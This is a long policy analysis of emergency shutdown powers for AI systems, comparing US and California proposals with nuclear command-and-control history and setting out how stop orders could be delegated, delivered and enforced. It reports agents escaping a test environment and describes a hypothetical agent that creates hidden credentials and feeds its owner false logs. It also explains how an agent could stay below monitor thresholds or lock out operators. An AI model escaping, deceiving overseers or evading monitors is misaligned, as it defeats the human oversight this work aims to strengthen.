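The bill has no procedure for starting a system again. An order doesn't expire, and the bill sets no standard the company must meet before the secretary lifts it. If engineers fix the fault on the tenth day, the period for asking the secretary to reconsider has already ended, on the second day. The company can only hope that the secretary agrees to look again, or argue in court that an order which was right when given has become wrong. After 60 days, the deadline for going to court has passed too.

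The secretary could also make the opposite error and, under pressure from customers, lift an order without any independent check that the fault was fixed. The bill could let an order lapse after a fixed period unless the secretary renewed it and gave reasons. For a system that might escape, the order would not lapse until someone outside the company had confirmed the repair.

#### Fines and broken switches

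Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. For other violations, such as failing to maintain an off switch, the limit is $2 million a day. These fines are large for most businesses, but a company that earned $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $27 million in revenue each day it obeyed, which is more than the maximum fine for refusing. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which such a company would probably fear more than the fine.

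The bill excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable when a faulty form delays an incident report. But it might also excuse a company whose off switch failed during an emergency, as long as it repaired the switch within a month. The company would then have little reason to look for such faults early, and the bill doesn't require anyone to test the switch before it is needed.

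#### Forged orders and absent officials

A company would also have to decide whether an order was genuine, and the bill contains no method for this. The threat of a fine would help an impostor, because an employee who received a convincing letter might obey it before checking. The duty to confirm compliance would probably shorten a forged stop but not prevent it, since the department would soon hear that the company had carried out an order the department never gave.

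The department could solve most of the problem without new legislation. It could give each company a telephone number to call and a key for checking the department's digital signature, and practise with both. For a brief stop of a research model, the call alone would be enough.

The bill also doesn't name anyone to act if the secretary is unreachable, though general federal law on acting officials would usually supply a replacement. The duty to consult is a less obvious weakness. If the director of national intelligence couldn't be reached, the secretary would have to choose between delaying the order and issuing it without consultation, which might leave it open to legal challenge. Requiring consultation only "where time allows" would fix this, but a similar phrase in NATO's nuclear guidelines gives the allies little assurance that they would be consulted.

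### California's recommendations

California has paid more attention to whether the switch would work. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18, asked a state agency for advice on changing the state's AI safety laws. One possible change was to require a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and have an independent verification organisation, a kind of licensed safety auditor, continually check that it worked. Regular outside checks are the obvious way to avoid Robert McNamara's mistake about the Minuteman locks.

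The agency published its recommendations on November 18, after consulting four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists a requirement that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would restrain development before any particular dangerous system existed.

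Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters report, adds that the state's power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Letting the company act first is a good protection against wrongful stops, because its engineers will usually know a narrower remedy than an official would. But OpenAI never refused to stop its agents in July, because at first it didn't know they had escaped. A law based on refusal would need to count a failure to respond within, say, an hour as a refusal. Otherwise a company that had missed the problem, or couldn't find the right engineer, would unintentionally block the order.

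The recommendations would also shorten the time for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The federal bill would allow 15 days from when the company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI connected the suspicious activity to its own agents on July 20, so it would have had until August 4 to report it under a 15-day limit and until July 22 under a 48-hour limit. It disclosed the incident on July 21, but a more secretive company might use all the time it had, and neither deadline would help if the company hadn't noticed the incident.

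Verification depends on the auditor's independence. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they can keep working with them. Such an auditor may hesitate to report that an expensive model's off switch has failed. The recommendations therefore suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies, and that the state should be able to revoke an auditor's licence for lack of independence. These are among the best parts of the plan, because the same problem would affect any arrangement in which a company chooses who inspects it.

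The governor's announcement gives the shutdown power to "the state" but does not name an official or define an emergency. A bill could do both, and legislators could introduce one when they returned to Sacramento on December 7. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Approving the verifiers will take longer, because the executive order gives the agency until May 1, 2027 just to publish the application procedure.

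According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. A state official could therefore give an order directly to companies whose models people use all over the world. That reach makes the power effective, but it also increases the damage from a mistake, and most of the people who lost a service would have no vote in California.

### Other proposals

Three members of the House, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, published an outline of another proposed federal law, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, explains that the act would include targeted authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That authority could be used before any harm happens, so it could cover an obedient model with dangerous abilities, which the AI Kill Switch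 Act probably wouldn't. But it also leaves more to the judgement of whoever holds the power.

The same post objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the outline's "serious and immediate danger" can be measured. It advises companies to write down observable signs in advance, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and to name a decision-maker and a deputy for each level of response. Lawmakers could do something similar by listing signs that always justify a short stop and setting a general standard for unforeseen cases. An official could then act quickly on a listed sign, but would have to give a fuller explanation for stopping a system on any other grounds.

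An updated version of a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal Office of AI Security, broaden incident reporting, and introduce civil penalties for near misses. The alarms at OpenAI on June 27 and July 5 might have counted as near misses, and an outside office that saw both could have asked why the tests were continuing. But penalties could discourage a company from recording such alarms, so a rule that punished only concealment would probably produce better information.

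Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that would let states adopt stronger protections. If the federal government and California both gained the power to order shutdowns, either could stop a company on its own. If each independently had a 10% chance of missing a necessary stop and a 1% chance of ordering an unnecessary one, the chance that both would miss a necessary stop would be 1%, and the chance of an unnecessary stop would rise to about 2%. The two would often rely on the same reports from the same company, so the reduction in missed stops would be smaller. They would also need to agree on restarts, or a company could satisfy one government and remain shut down by the other.

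Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Sanders also wants to pause the development of advanced AI. Congress would decide to stop every company at once, so no official would have to judge an individual incident in a hurry. A vote of Congress is much harder for one person to abuse than an official's order, but a mistaken vote would also be much slower to correct.

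Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president has the power to declare a national emergency. A company could easily have confirmed that the declaration came from Sanders, but he had no authority to make it. A signature on a stop order can likewise prove who sent it but not that the law authorizes that person to send it, which is a reason to publish a list of the officials who have that authority.

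The British government refused an amendment that would have created a power to shut down data centres. Such a power would not depend on the cooperation of the company that made the model, and it could be used against a customer running published weights on rented machines. But many unrelated businesses share a large data centre, and all of them would go offline unless the operator could isolate the dangerous system.

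None of these proposals was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline. Sanders planned to try again in January, when Gioino expected him to have a Senate majority behind him. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers in the last weeks before the new members arrived, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the AI Kill Switch Act. The Commerce Department's export powers remain available whether or not that act passes. The act's appeals and proportionality rule would bind only the homeland security secretary, so a government that wanted to avoid them could send another export letter.

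### Objections and the supporters' case

The AI Kill Switch Act addresses part of the criticism that Lisa Klaassen and Frazier made in Lawfare. It names the official who gives the order, which is enough under ordinary circumstances. It also lists the possible actions and lets the secretary choose among them. That discretion is hard to avoid because nobody can predict which part of a system will cause the next incident. Klaassen and Frazier are more persuasive when they complain that lawmakers haven't made clear when a stop would be justified. The act defines an incident broadly enough to include a misbehaving shopping agent, yet it is unclear whether the definition covers the July escape.

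Klaassen and Frazier also cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. When the public is this worried, an official may find it safer to stop a harmless system than to explain later why a dangerous one kept running. Officials would then be less likely to leave a dangerous system running, but their reluctance to act would no longer protect harmless ones, which makes a clear standard and a quick appeal more important.

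The bill's supporters point to a different gap in the law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes human control. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to the brakes that let a car go fast, and expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers that their competitors can't. If he is right, companies would build good switches without being told to. But a company may not use even a good switch when doing so would interrupt its own business, so the secretary's power to order a shutdown is the more important half of the bill.

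Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful models. That requirement is the least disputed part of the bill, and the poll is weak evidence about whether the homeland security secretary should be able to order a shutdown without anyone's consent.

An opinion article in CyberScoop rejects even the technical requirement, because compulsory controls could introduce new weaknesses across digital infrastructure. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s. The government would have kept the keys to every chip so it could read messages with a warrant, and critics feared that anyone who stole the keys could read the messages too.

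The comparison fits some AI stops better than others. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would send an order, and the company's staff would carry it out with controls most companies need anyway. The government would hold no key and have no direct connection to the company's computers, so a thief who broke into the department would find nothing that could turn off a model, but might learn to forge a convincing order. The Clipper Chip is a closer match for licensed chips, because whoever controlled the signing keys could disable them all. The objection would also be stronger if companies responded to the bill by connecting every product to a single switch so they could comply quickly.

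*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), published in the *Washington Examiner* in July, presents a more alarming version of the argument. It opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked out its operators by changing the passwords on its servers. An order from the secretary would then achieve nothing, because the people who received it couldn't get in. This is another reason to keep an off switch on equipment that the company's models can't reach.

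CyberScoop's article proposes that Congress require red-teaming, stronger security and clear rules on who pays for damage. These measures would reduce the number of emergencies, but none would stop a system that was already causing harm. Liability is already being tested in California, where the attorney general has sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Compulsory red-teaming would also mean more tests like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from, and each test would need someone with the authority to end it.

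## Delegation when the top cannot be reached

The AI Kill Switch Act would give its emergency power to a single cabinet secretary. During an incident, the secretary might be on a plane with no working phone, might believe a false report, or might need three hours to understand a problem that does its damage in one hour. Nuclear states have planned for missing leaders since the 1950s, mainly because an enemy might kill them.

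### Why an enemy would strike the leader first

Decapitation, an attack on the leaders and command centres that would order a nuclear strike, is tempting whenever one person's death can disable a whole force. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and only its president can release them. An enemy that destroys 70 of the missiles will face the other 30. If killing the president instead has a 90% chance of paralysing the force, the enemy will face ten missiles on average. It would still have a one in ten chance of facing all 100, which should deter most governments, but perhaps not one that already expects an attack.

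*NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press, 2019) estimates that an attack on American nuclear forces would have to hit about 500 targets, while the command system probably has only a few dozen critical sites. Disabling those sites even briefly could delay a launch long enough for other weapons to destroy the missiles on the ground.

A country can name successors in advance. According to Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, India has an alternate chain of command in case its prime minister dies. American law passes the presidency to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, the Senate's president pro tempore, and the cabinet. Feaver and Geers doubt that this would work in a nuclear war, because an attack could kill or isolate many of these people at once, and few of them would know the war plans. They also reject an automatic handover to the next military officer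 in line, because several people might each believe they were in charge as contact with different officials was lost and restored.

### Eisenhower's instructions

The United States chose predelegation, which is permission given in advance for subordinates to act under stated conditions if they can't reach their superiors. President Eisenhower first predelegated the use of nuclear weapons for air defence in the mid-1950s, and he approved a broader authorisation in May 1957. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the detailed instructions that followed, which went to the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others. Eisenhower expected only six or seven commanders to read them, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

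The instructions listed the attacks that could justify a nuclear response without the president's approval. These included a submarine firing missiles at the United States, an attack on a major American force, a major assault on foreign territory where such forces were stationed, and a nuclear attack on the United States. Eisenhower edited the drafts to keep a minor clash or a false report from setting off a war. But a conventional attack could still justify a nuclear response. As Burr points out, if Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war.

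Commanders had less freedom to act alone when the act might escalate further. McGeorge Bundy summarised the rules for President Johnson in a 1964 memo, published by the National Security Archive. Commanders could act without consulting the president only against threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. In other cases they first had to "make every effort" to consult him, as far as the survival of their command allowed. If the Soviet Union attacked American forces abroad, a commander who couldn't reach the president could strike the attackers, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. Eisenhower didn't want commanders to pass the authority further down without his specific approval.

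An early draft of the instructions, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), limited commanders to the number and size of weapons they needed and required them to report to the president immediately. Under the final instructions, their authority lasted only until someone could reach the president or his successor.

A commander also had to decide whether silence from Washington meant that it had been destroyed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required him to identify every possible means of communication beforehand. He could assume that an attack had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible.

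Trying every channel can greatly change a commander's estimate of whether an attack has happened. Suppose that on a tense day the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, that an attack would cut every channel, and that each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of failing by accident. A commander who finds one channel dead should put the chance of an attack at about 1%, because accidental faults are a hundred times as common. If three channels are dead and their faults are independent, the chance of an attack is about 99%, because all three would fail by accident only one day in a million. The calculation does not hold if one damaged cable or one storm can disable all three.

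None of these limits physically prevented a commander from exceeding them. Feaver and Geers explain that a commander authorised to act after all communication has failed must already hold everything needed to give a valid order, so he can make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. General Curtis LeMay, the former head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. The declassified conditions did not cover aircraft still on the ground.

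Instructions can also go out of date. By October 1968, a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that commanders could respond against only one country. The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the permissions in 1976, and whether any exist today is secret.

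During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority, although he had approved the instructions that March. Because the arrangement was secret, voters could not judge it, and it could do little to deter a strike on Washington unless the Soviet Union at least suspected that it existed.

### Letters of last resort

Britain has four missile submarines and keeps one on patrol at all times. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) describes what happens if the country's leaders die. In a crisis, the prime minister can name deputies to take over the nuclear decision. If an attack kills the deputies and also destroys the communications network, the submarine's captain opens a letter of last resort, which each prime minister writes shortly after taking office.

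Forces News reports that the handwritten letter is kept in a safe inside another safe and that, as far as anyone knows, it can give the captain one of four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use his own judgement, or put the submarine under American or Australian command if possible. Eisenhower's instructions left the decision to a commander under stated conditions, whereas the letter usually contains the prime minister's decision, made without knowing who will attack or what retaliation could still achieve.

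The letters deter an enemy whatever orders they contain, because only the sitting prime minister knows those orders and the enemy can't rule out retaliation. A prime minister who would never kill millions of people in revenge can therefore order restraint and lose almost no deterrence, provided the order stays secret.

The captain can't easily check whether Britain still has a government, because a submarine on patrol stays silent to avoid giving away its position. He has to complete a long, multi-stage procedure before he may open the letter. The procedure can be slow because an enemy can't easily find the submarine and destroy its missiles in the meantime. *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September that a Trident relay system had failed catastrophically in mid-air. The Ministry of Defence wouldn't say whether the cause was weather or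 sabotage. Britain sends its orders by several routes, so the loss of one link shouldn't lead a captain to open the letter. But the failure shows why silence on a single channel is poor evidence that the government is gone.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's solution, Perimeter, relied partly on machines. Feaver and Geers refer to it by its nickname, Dead Hand, and say it provided for a nuclear response if it detected physical signs of a nuclear strike. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. Its equipment would then look for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether the links to the high command had failed. If both conditions held, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below.

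Russian officers have confirmed that Perimeter exists, and historians broadly agree that it used command rockets. How automatic it was is still disputed. According to Hoffman, Soviet leaders considered a version that would launch with no human decision and rejected it in favour of one with a crew. Other accounts describe a machine that could fire the whole arsenal by itself. The crew's orders are still secret, so their presence doesn't settle how automatic the system was. If those orders told them to launch whenever the conditions were met, they would have had almost no discretion.

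Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the command system, argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. Leaders who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning was true and they were killed. Perimeter could restrain Soviet leaders in this way even if it was kept secret, but it could deter an American strike on Moscow only if the United States knew about it.

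### The dangers of handing over control in a crisis

Arceneaux sorts nuclear states by when they give lower commanders the ability to fire. Britain does so in peacetime and India only late in a crisis. He places "conditional control" between them, where a state holds its weapons tightly in peacetime and hands them out early in a crisis. Pakistan is his main example. Its weapons have coded locks, but technicians at the bases can probably bypass them, and a field commander who lost contact with his superiors could apparently authorise nuclear use.

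Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that an early handover can lead to a nuclear war that neither side intended. Assembling and moving warheads looks like preparation for an attack, so the opponent may strike first. Officers also gain influence over nuclear operations just when political leaders may be trying to reduce tensions, and each side is more likely to misread the other's actions.

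He worries most about Russia. In peacetime, a nuclear order requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff to work together. As a crisis began, Russia would probably move warheads, mainly those for its shorter-range weapons, from its twelve central storage sites to bases with missiles and aircraft. Western intelligence might see the movement and conclude that a strike was coming. If NATO or Ukraine then attacked the warheads, Russia would have a reason to fire them before losing them. All this could happen without anyone crossing one of Russia's stated red lines.

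North Korea faces much stronger conventional forces and has no known code locks on its nuclear weapons. Arceneaux thinks a large American and South Korean military exercise could persuade Kim Jong Un that an invasion was coming and lead him to hand out weapons. China keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, and a political officer releases the warheads only on orders from the top, so Arceneaux expects a crisis with China to be less likely to escalate by accident. These routes to war are plausible, but no war has started in these ways, so nobody can say how likely they are.

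Arceneaux accepts that tight central control may leave a state unable to answer a first strike. Press explains how this weakness could lead to war. Since 1991, almost every major American military operation has begun with air and missile strikes on radars, communications and leaders. Against a nuclear-armed country, such strikes could amount to decapitation even if Washington did not intend it. A government that lost its radars might disperse its weapons and let local commanders fire them. The early handover of launch authority that Arceneaux fears may therefore be a response to an attack on central control.

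Arceneaux's comparison suggests that this fear doesn't explain most delegation. India has two nuclear-armed neighbours that could strike it quickly, yet it keeps tight control. Pakistan prepares to delegate mainly because the Indian army is stronger than its own, and Britain delegates largely because its politicians trust the navy. His theory, which also considers domestic threats to the government, correctly classifies nine of ten cases. That is a good fit, though a good fit is easier to achieve with so few countries.

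Both arguments can be right, because a central command is the safest arrangement if it can survive an attack, but tempts the enemy to attack if it can't. For AI, Arceneaux's warning about timing matters most. A company that waits for an emergency before deciding who may stop a system will hand out that authority while its staff are confused and frightened. If operators have permission from the start, the main danger is that one of them uses it wrongly, which would be catastrophic with a missile but is usually tolerable with an off switch.

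### Cyber defence as a middle case

Feaver and Geers compared nuclear weapons with military networks to see whether the officers defending those networks also needed advance permission to act. Cyber attacks, like nuclear ones, can come quickly and by surprise, and political leaders may not understand the technology. A cyber attack can do its damage before a commander has gathered any evidence, so Feaver and Geers expect some defences to act automatically. They think automatic defence should be easy to authorise, although automatic retaliation was one of the greatest fears about nuclear predelegation.

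They would delegate most freely when the defender acts on its own network. An administrator can block hostile traffic without knowing who sent it, and usually has the authority already. Next, a military team might end a single hostile process on the attacking computer and leave the rest running. As a last resort, it might disable the whole computer, which could also be running a service that another country's hospitals need. The risk of harming bystanders rises at each step, and serious retaliation would also require identifying the attacker.

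The same limits suit AI. In July 2026, OpenAI could have stopped its escaped agents with little risk to anyone else. If Hugging Face, the company under attack, had tried to disable the computers the attack seemed to come from, it might have disabled another victim's machines that the agents had taken over. Operators should therefore have broad advance permission to stop systems they run, but very narrow permission to act against anyone else's.

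Feaver and Geers also argue that the need for advance permission is weaker in cyber conflict than in nuclear war, because the effects of cyber attacks are often temporary and the president will normally still be alive to respond. That reasoning applies to a chatbot that has started insulting customers, which can be left until a manager is available, but not to an agent that is copying itself to new machines, which may become harder to stop every hour. They also warn that rules for delegation can become outdated quickly as technology changes. A list of stop conditions written for one model should expire when the company replaces that model.

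### Stopping an AI system when nobody answers

The person in charge of an AI system may be unreachable, deceived or too slow. Companies and governments could respond by giving operators advance permission to stop the system, by having it stop automatically when certain measured conditions occur, or by making it halt unless someone renews its permission to run. Each reduces missed stops and increases wrongful ones in a different way.

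| | Advance permission for operators | Automatic stop | Halt unless renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person in charge is unreachable | An operator can stop the system | The system stops when it meets the conditions | The system stops when its permission expires |
| If that person is deceived | Helps if the operator has better information | Helps if the measurements are harder to fake | Doesn't help, because that person keeps renewing |
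| If that person is too slow | Can work within minutes | Can work within seconds | Helps only if permission expires quickly |
| Main causes of wrongful stops | Panic, misjudgement, bribery | False alarms, deliberate triggering | Network faults, absent signers |

#### Advance permission for operators

Much of Eisenhower's approach would suit an AI company. The company could specify which positions hold the authority to stop a system, which signs justify a stop, and how much the operator may stop, and it could require an immediate report. His rule about consulting first should be reversed, so that an operator who can pause a research model with little disruption does so before calling the manager. It would also be a mistake to share his reluctance to delegate the authority further down, since the junior engineer on the night shift may be the only person who sees the alarm.

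A government could delegate the authority to stop AI systems in the same way. The homeland security secretary could authorise a duty officer to suspend a single AI system for six hours if the secretary didn't answer within ten minutes. A longer or wider stop would still need the secretary's approval.

Permission to stop a system doesn't help if the operator sees no reason to use it, as happened at OpenAI on June 27, 2026. A stricter rule would have required the responders to stop the test run unless someone could explain the alarm. This rule would cause more mistaken stops, but they do little harm in a test with no customers. The company should also promise not to punish operators for mistaken stops made in good faith, or they will wait until they are sure.

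#### Automatic stops

An automatic stop can act faster than any person. It might end a test as soon as an agent contacts a computer outside the test network or uses a password that nobody gave it. But the monitor that triggers the stop will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a company starts 10,000 agent runs a day, one of which is dangerous, and its monitor catches 99% of dangerous runs but also stops 0.1% of safe ones. It will stop about ten safe runs for every dangerous one, and miss a dangerous run about once every 100 days.

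Perimeter reportedly required signs of explosions as well as dead communication links, and a company could also require two signs before stopping a run. If a second monitor is just as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, wrongful stops fall from ten a day to one every 100 days. Missed stops double, from about one to about two every 100 days. With these figures, requiring both signs is better unless a missed stop is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful one. If both monitors use the same faulty log, the second adds almost nothing.

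Automatic stops also create vulnerabilities. Someone who wanted to shut down a service could imitate the signs of an escape, and an agent that learned the trigger could stay just below its threshold, for example by copying data slowly. The trigger conditions therefore need regular testing, and operators must still be able to stop a system that hasn't met them.

#### Permission that expires

A system that needs renewed permission will stop even if everyone in charge is dead or the agent has cut its own connection to them. Licensed chips are one way to require renewal. A company could also give an agent passwords that expire every hour unless a supervisor renews them. This remedy is the weakest against deception, because a supervisor who wrongly believes the agent is safe will keep renewing the passwords. Staff may also start to renew them without checking the agent, or write a program to do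 it for them.

Permission that expires unless renewed gives an enemy a new reason to attack the people in charge, because isolating the officials or computers that renew it could shut down a country's AI. With an ordinary off switch, the reason to attack them is to keep a dangerous system running. Naming deputies in advance, as British prime ministers can in a crisis, helps in both situations, as long as the deputies don't all work in the same building or depend on the same network.

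### When a delegated stop can't be undone

A president can't recall missiles that a commander launched while the president was out of reach, but a manager can usually restart an AI system that an operator stopped. A mistaken stop then lasts only until the manager can be reached. If the stop costs $50,000 an hour and the manager answers within two hours, the mistake costs at most $100,000. A company can therefore safely delegate a stop to someone it wouldn't trust with an irreversible decision.

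But operators would use this authority when they couldn't reach their superiors, so there might be nobody to correct them. If nobody authorized to restart the system answered for three days, the same mistake would cost $3.6 million. Every delegated stop therefore needs a reviewer who is available when the usual managers aren't.

Restarting the software may also fail to undo the harm caused by stopping it. An air defence system that stops for ten minutes may miss the attack it was built to detect. For such systems, delegation is safer if the operator can switch to an older version or to manual control. If neither is available, the operator should be able to cut off a single faulty function, and a complete shutdown should need a second person unless the system is already causing serious harm.

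Stops that are harmless one at a time can also do damage together. Suppose twenty companies use the same monitoring product, and a faulty update makes it report an escape at all of them. Each stop would be easy to reverse, but customers who planned to switch to another company's model would find it stopped too. Companies whose services back each other up should use different triggers, and an operator who sees several of them stop at once should check the monitoring product before assuming every model has escaped.

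## Making a stop order take effect

Someone with advance permission can order a stop when the usual official or manager is out of reach. The order still has to arrive, be believed, and stop the system. Nuclear forces have worked on delivering orders for decades because they expect to send them while an enemy is attacking their communications equipment.

### Several routes for one message

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the United States would send a launch order. The command centre would send the same short, encrypted message by radio, by satellite and through aircraft at the same time, so an enemy would have to block every route to stop it. The crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, so they don't have to call back, which matters most to a submarine trying to stay hidden.

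The main command centre is in the Pentagon, with hardened alternatives at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania and Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. These sites can't move, and modern earth-penetrating weapons threaten even the ones under mountains. Many important sites are also clustered around Washington and Colorado Springs, so one coordinated attack or natural disaster could damage several.

Aircraft are harder to hit than command centres on the ground. In the 1960s, Strategic Air Command began keeping a command centre, known as Looking Glass, in the air around the clock. Today the Navy's E-6B can trail a long wire antenna to reach submerged submarines, and can send launch commands to land-based missiles if the ground centres are out of action. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, would carry the president or the defense secretary. Both aircraft depend on airbases, in-flight refuelling and safe airspace,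 and the ageing E-4Bs are hard to maintain.

Satellites reach forces all over the world and can resist jamming, but there are few of them. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called the missile-warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The main communications satellites carry mostly conventional military messages, so an enemy who attacked them to win a conventional war would damage the nuclear link too, perhaps without meaning to.

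These routes have different weaknesses, so one event is unlikely to close them all. If an AI company sends stop orders by email, chat and an internal dashboard, a single network failure may close all three. A telephone line from another provider would add more protection than a fourth internal tool. The company also shouldn't send stop commands over the network that carries its ordinary work, because engineers who suspect an intruder may begin by isolating that network, which would cut off their own stop commands.

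Each extra route also gives an impostor another way in and adds equipment to maintain. Hays notes that the old analogue parts of the nuclear system are immune to some kinds of hacking, and that the danger is growing where engineers connect them to newer digital parts. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) summarises a workshop of fifty specialists who kept returning to the principle that "complexity is the enemy of security". The specialists also counted trained people as part of a weapon system. An AI company is probably better off with two or three simple routes that the night shift has used before than with ten that only their designer understands.

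Hays would put resilience ahead of speed, and wants the nuclear system to lose its abilities gradually under attack rather than all at once. A company could plan its stops the same way. If it can't suspend an agent, it should still be able to close the account the agent uses, and if that fails, to disconnect the machines.

### How long the June order took

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic is a rare government stop that outsiders can time from the first demand to its effect. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials called the company at 1:15 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw its most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reports that in several later calls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the security flaw worrying the government was narrow. The deadline passed, and the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's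 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), a blog post named after Anthropic's statement, records when the model stopped answering. Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short request about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, and the next request failed at 9:59. The stop therefore took effect for Willison 4 hours and 38 minutes after the written order, and 8 hours and 44 minutes after the first call.

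By comparison, crews could launch land-based missiles within a few minutes of a nuclear launch order. They can act quickly because they have rehearsed one action and don't have to work out what the order means. Anthropic had to decide how to comply with an order about foreign nationals when it couldn't tell which users were foreign. That may explain much of the delay, though the timings alone don't show how much of it was due to legal work and how much to engineering.

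Nearly five hours was probably tolerable for a commercial model with a disputed flaw, but it would be far too long for an agent copying itself to new machines. Anthropic also cooperated, had full control of the model, and could be reached by phone, so this is close to the easiest case a government could face.

### Cutting off the electricity

In a harder case, the developer can't or won't stop the system, and officials may consider cutting its power. Colgan and colleagues make this the last of six steps because it is the least precise and the most costly. Their steps are similar to the levels of intervention that Feldgoise and colleagues describe, but they also give a reason why each step might fail.

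| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the AI and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The AI has credentials nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
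| 4. Shut down the site | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Compel network companies to cut the connections | Network operators and the data centre | Officials miss one connection, or their legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses machines abroad |

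Colgan and colleagues imagine a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. They don't use a threat to civilisation because officials facing one might quickly disregard legal obstacles. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs the agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives its owner false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

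The developer can't stop this agent, because the licence gives it no control over the modified model or the machines. Cancelling the agent's credentials won't be enough, because the agent has created new ones under the firm's verified account and nobody has a complete list. The scenario is invented, but licensing a model, adapting it and renting space for it are ordinary business arrangements.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that even in this case, American officials couldn't lawfully cut the power quickly. The five failure modes they identify include the difficulty of finding the hardware, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the agent could be at any of a large number of sites, many small and inconspicuous. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through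 the courts, and the grid is "at best a weak backstop".

Backup power is a serious obstacle to stopping an agent by cutting the electricity supply, because data-centre operators install it to keep machines running through an outage. It kept data centres running in both of the recent events that Colgan and colleagues cite. Suppose a court takes three days to approve an order and the site has two days of fuel. The agent could run for five days after officials first asked for the order, or longer if more fuel was delivered. To stop the generators, officials would need the operator's help or access to the building. With either, they could switch off the agent's machines and leave the other tenants' machines running.

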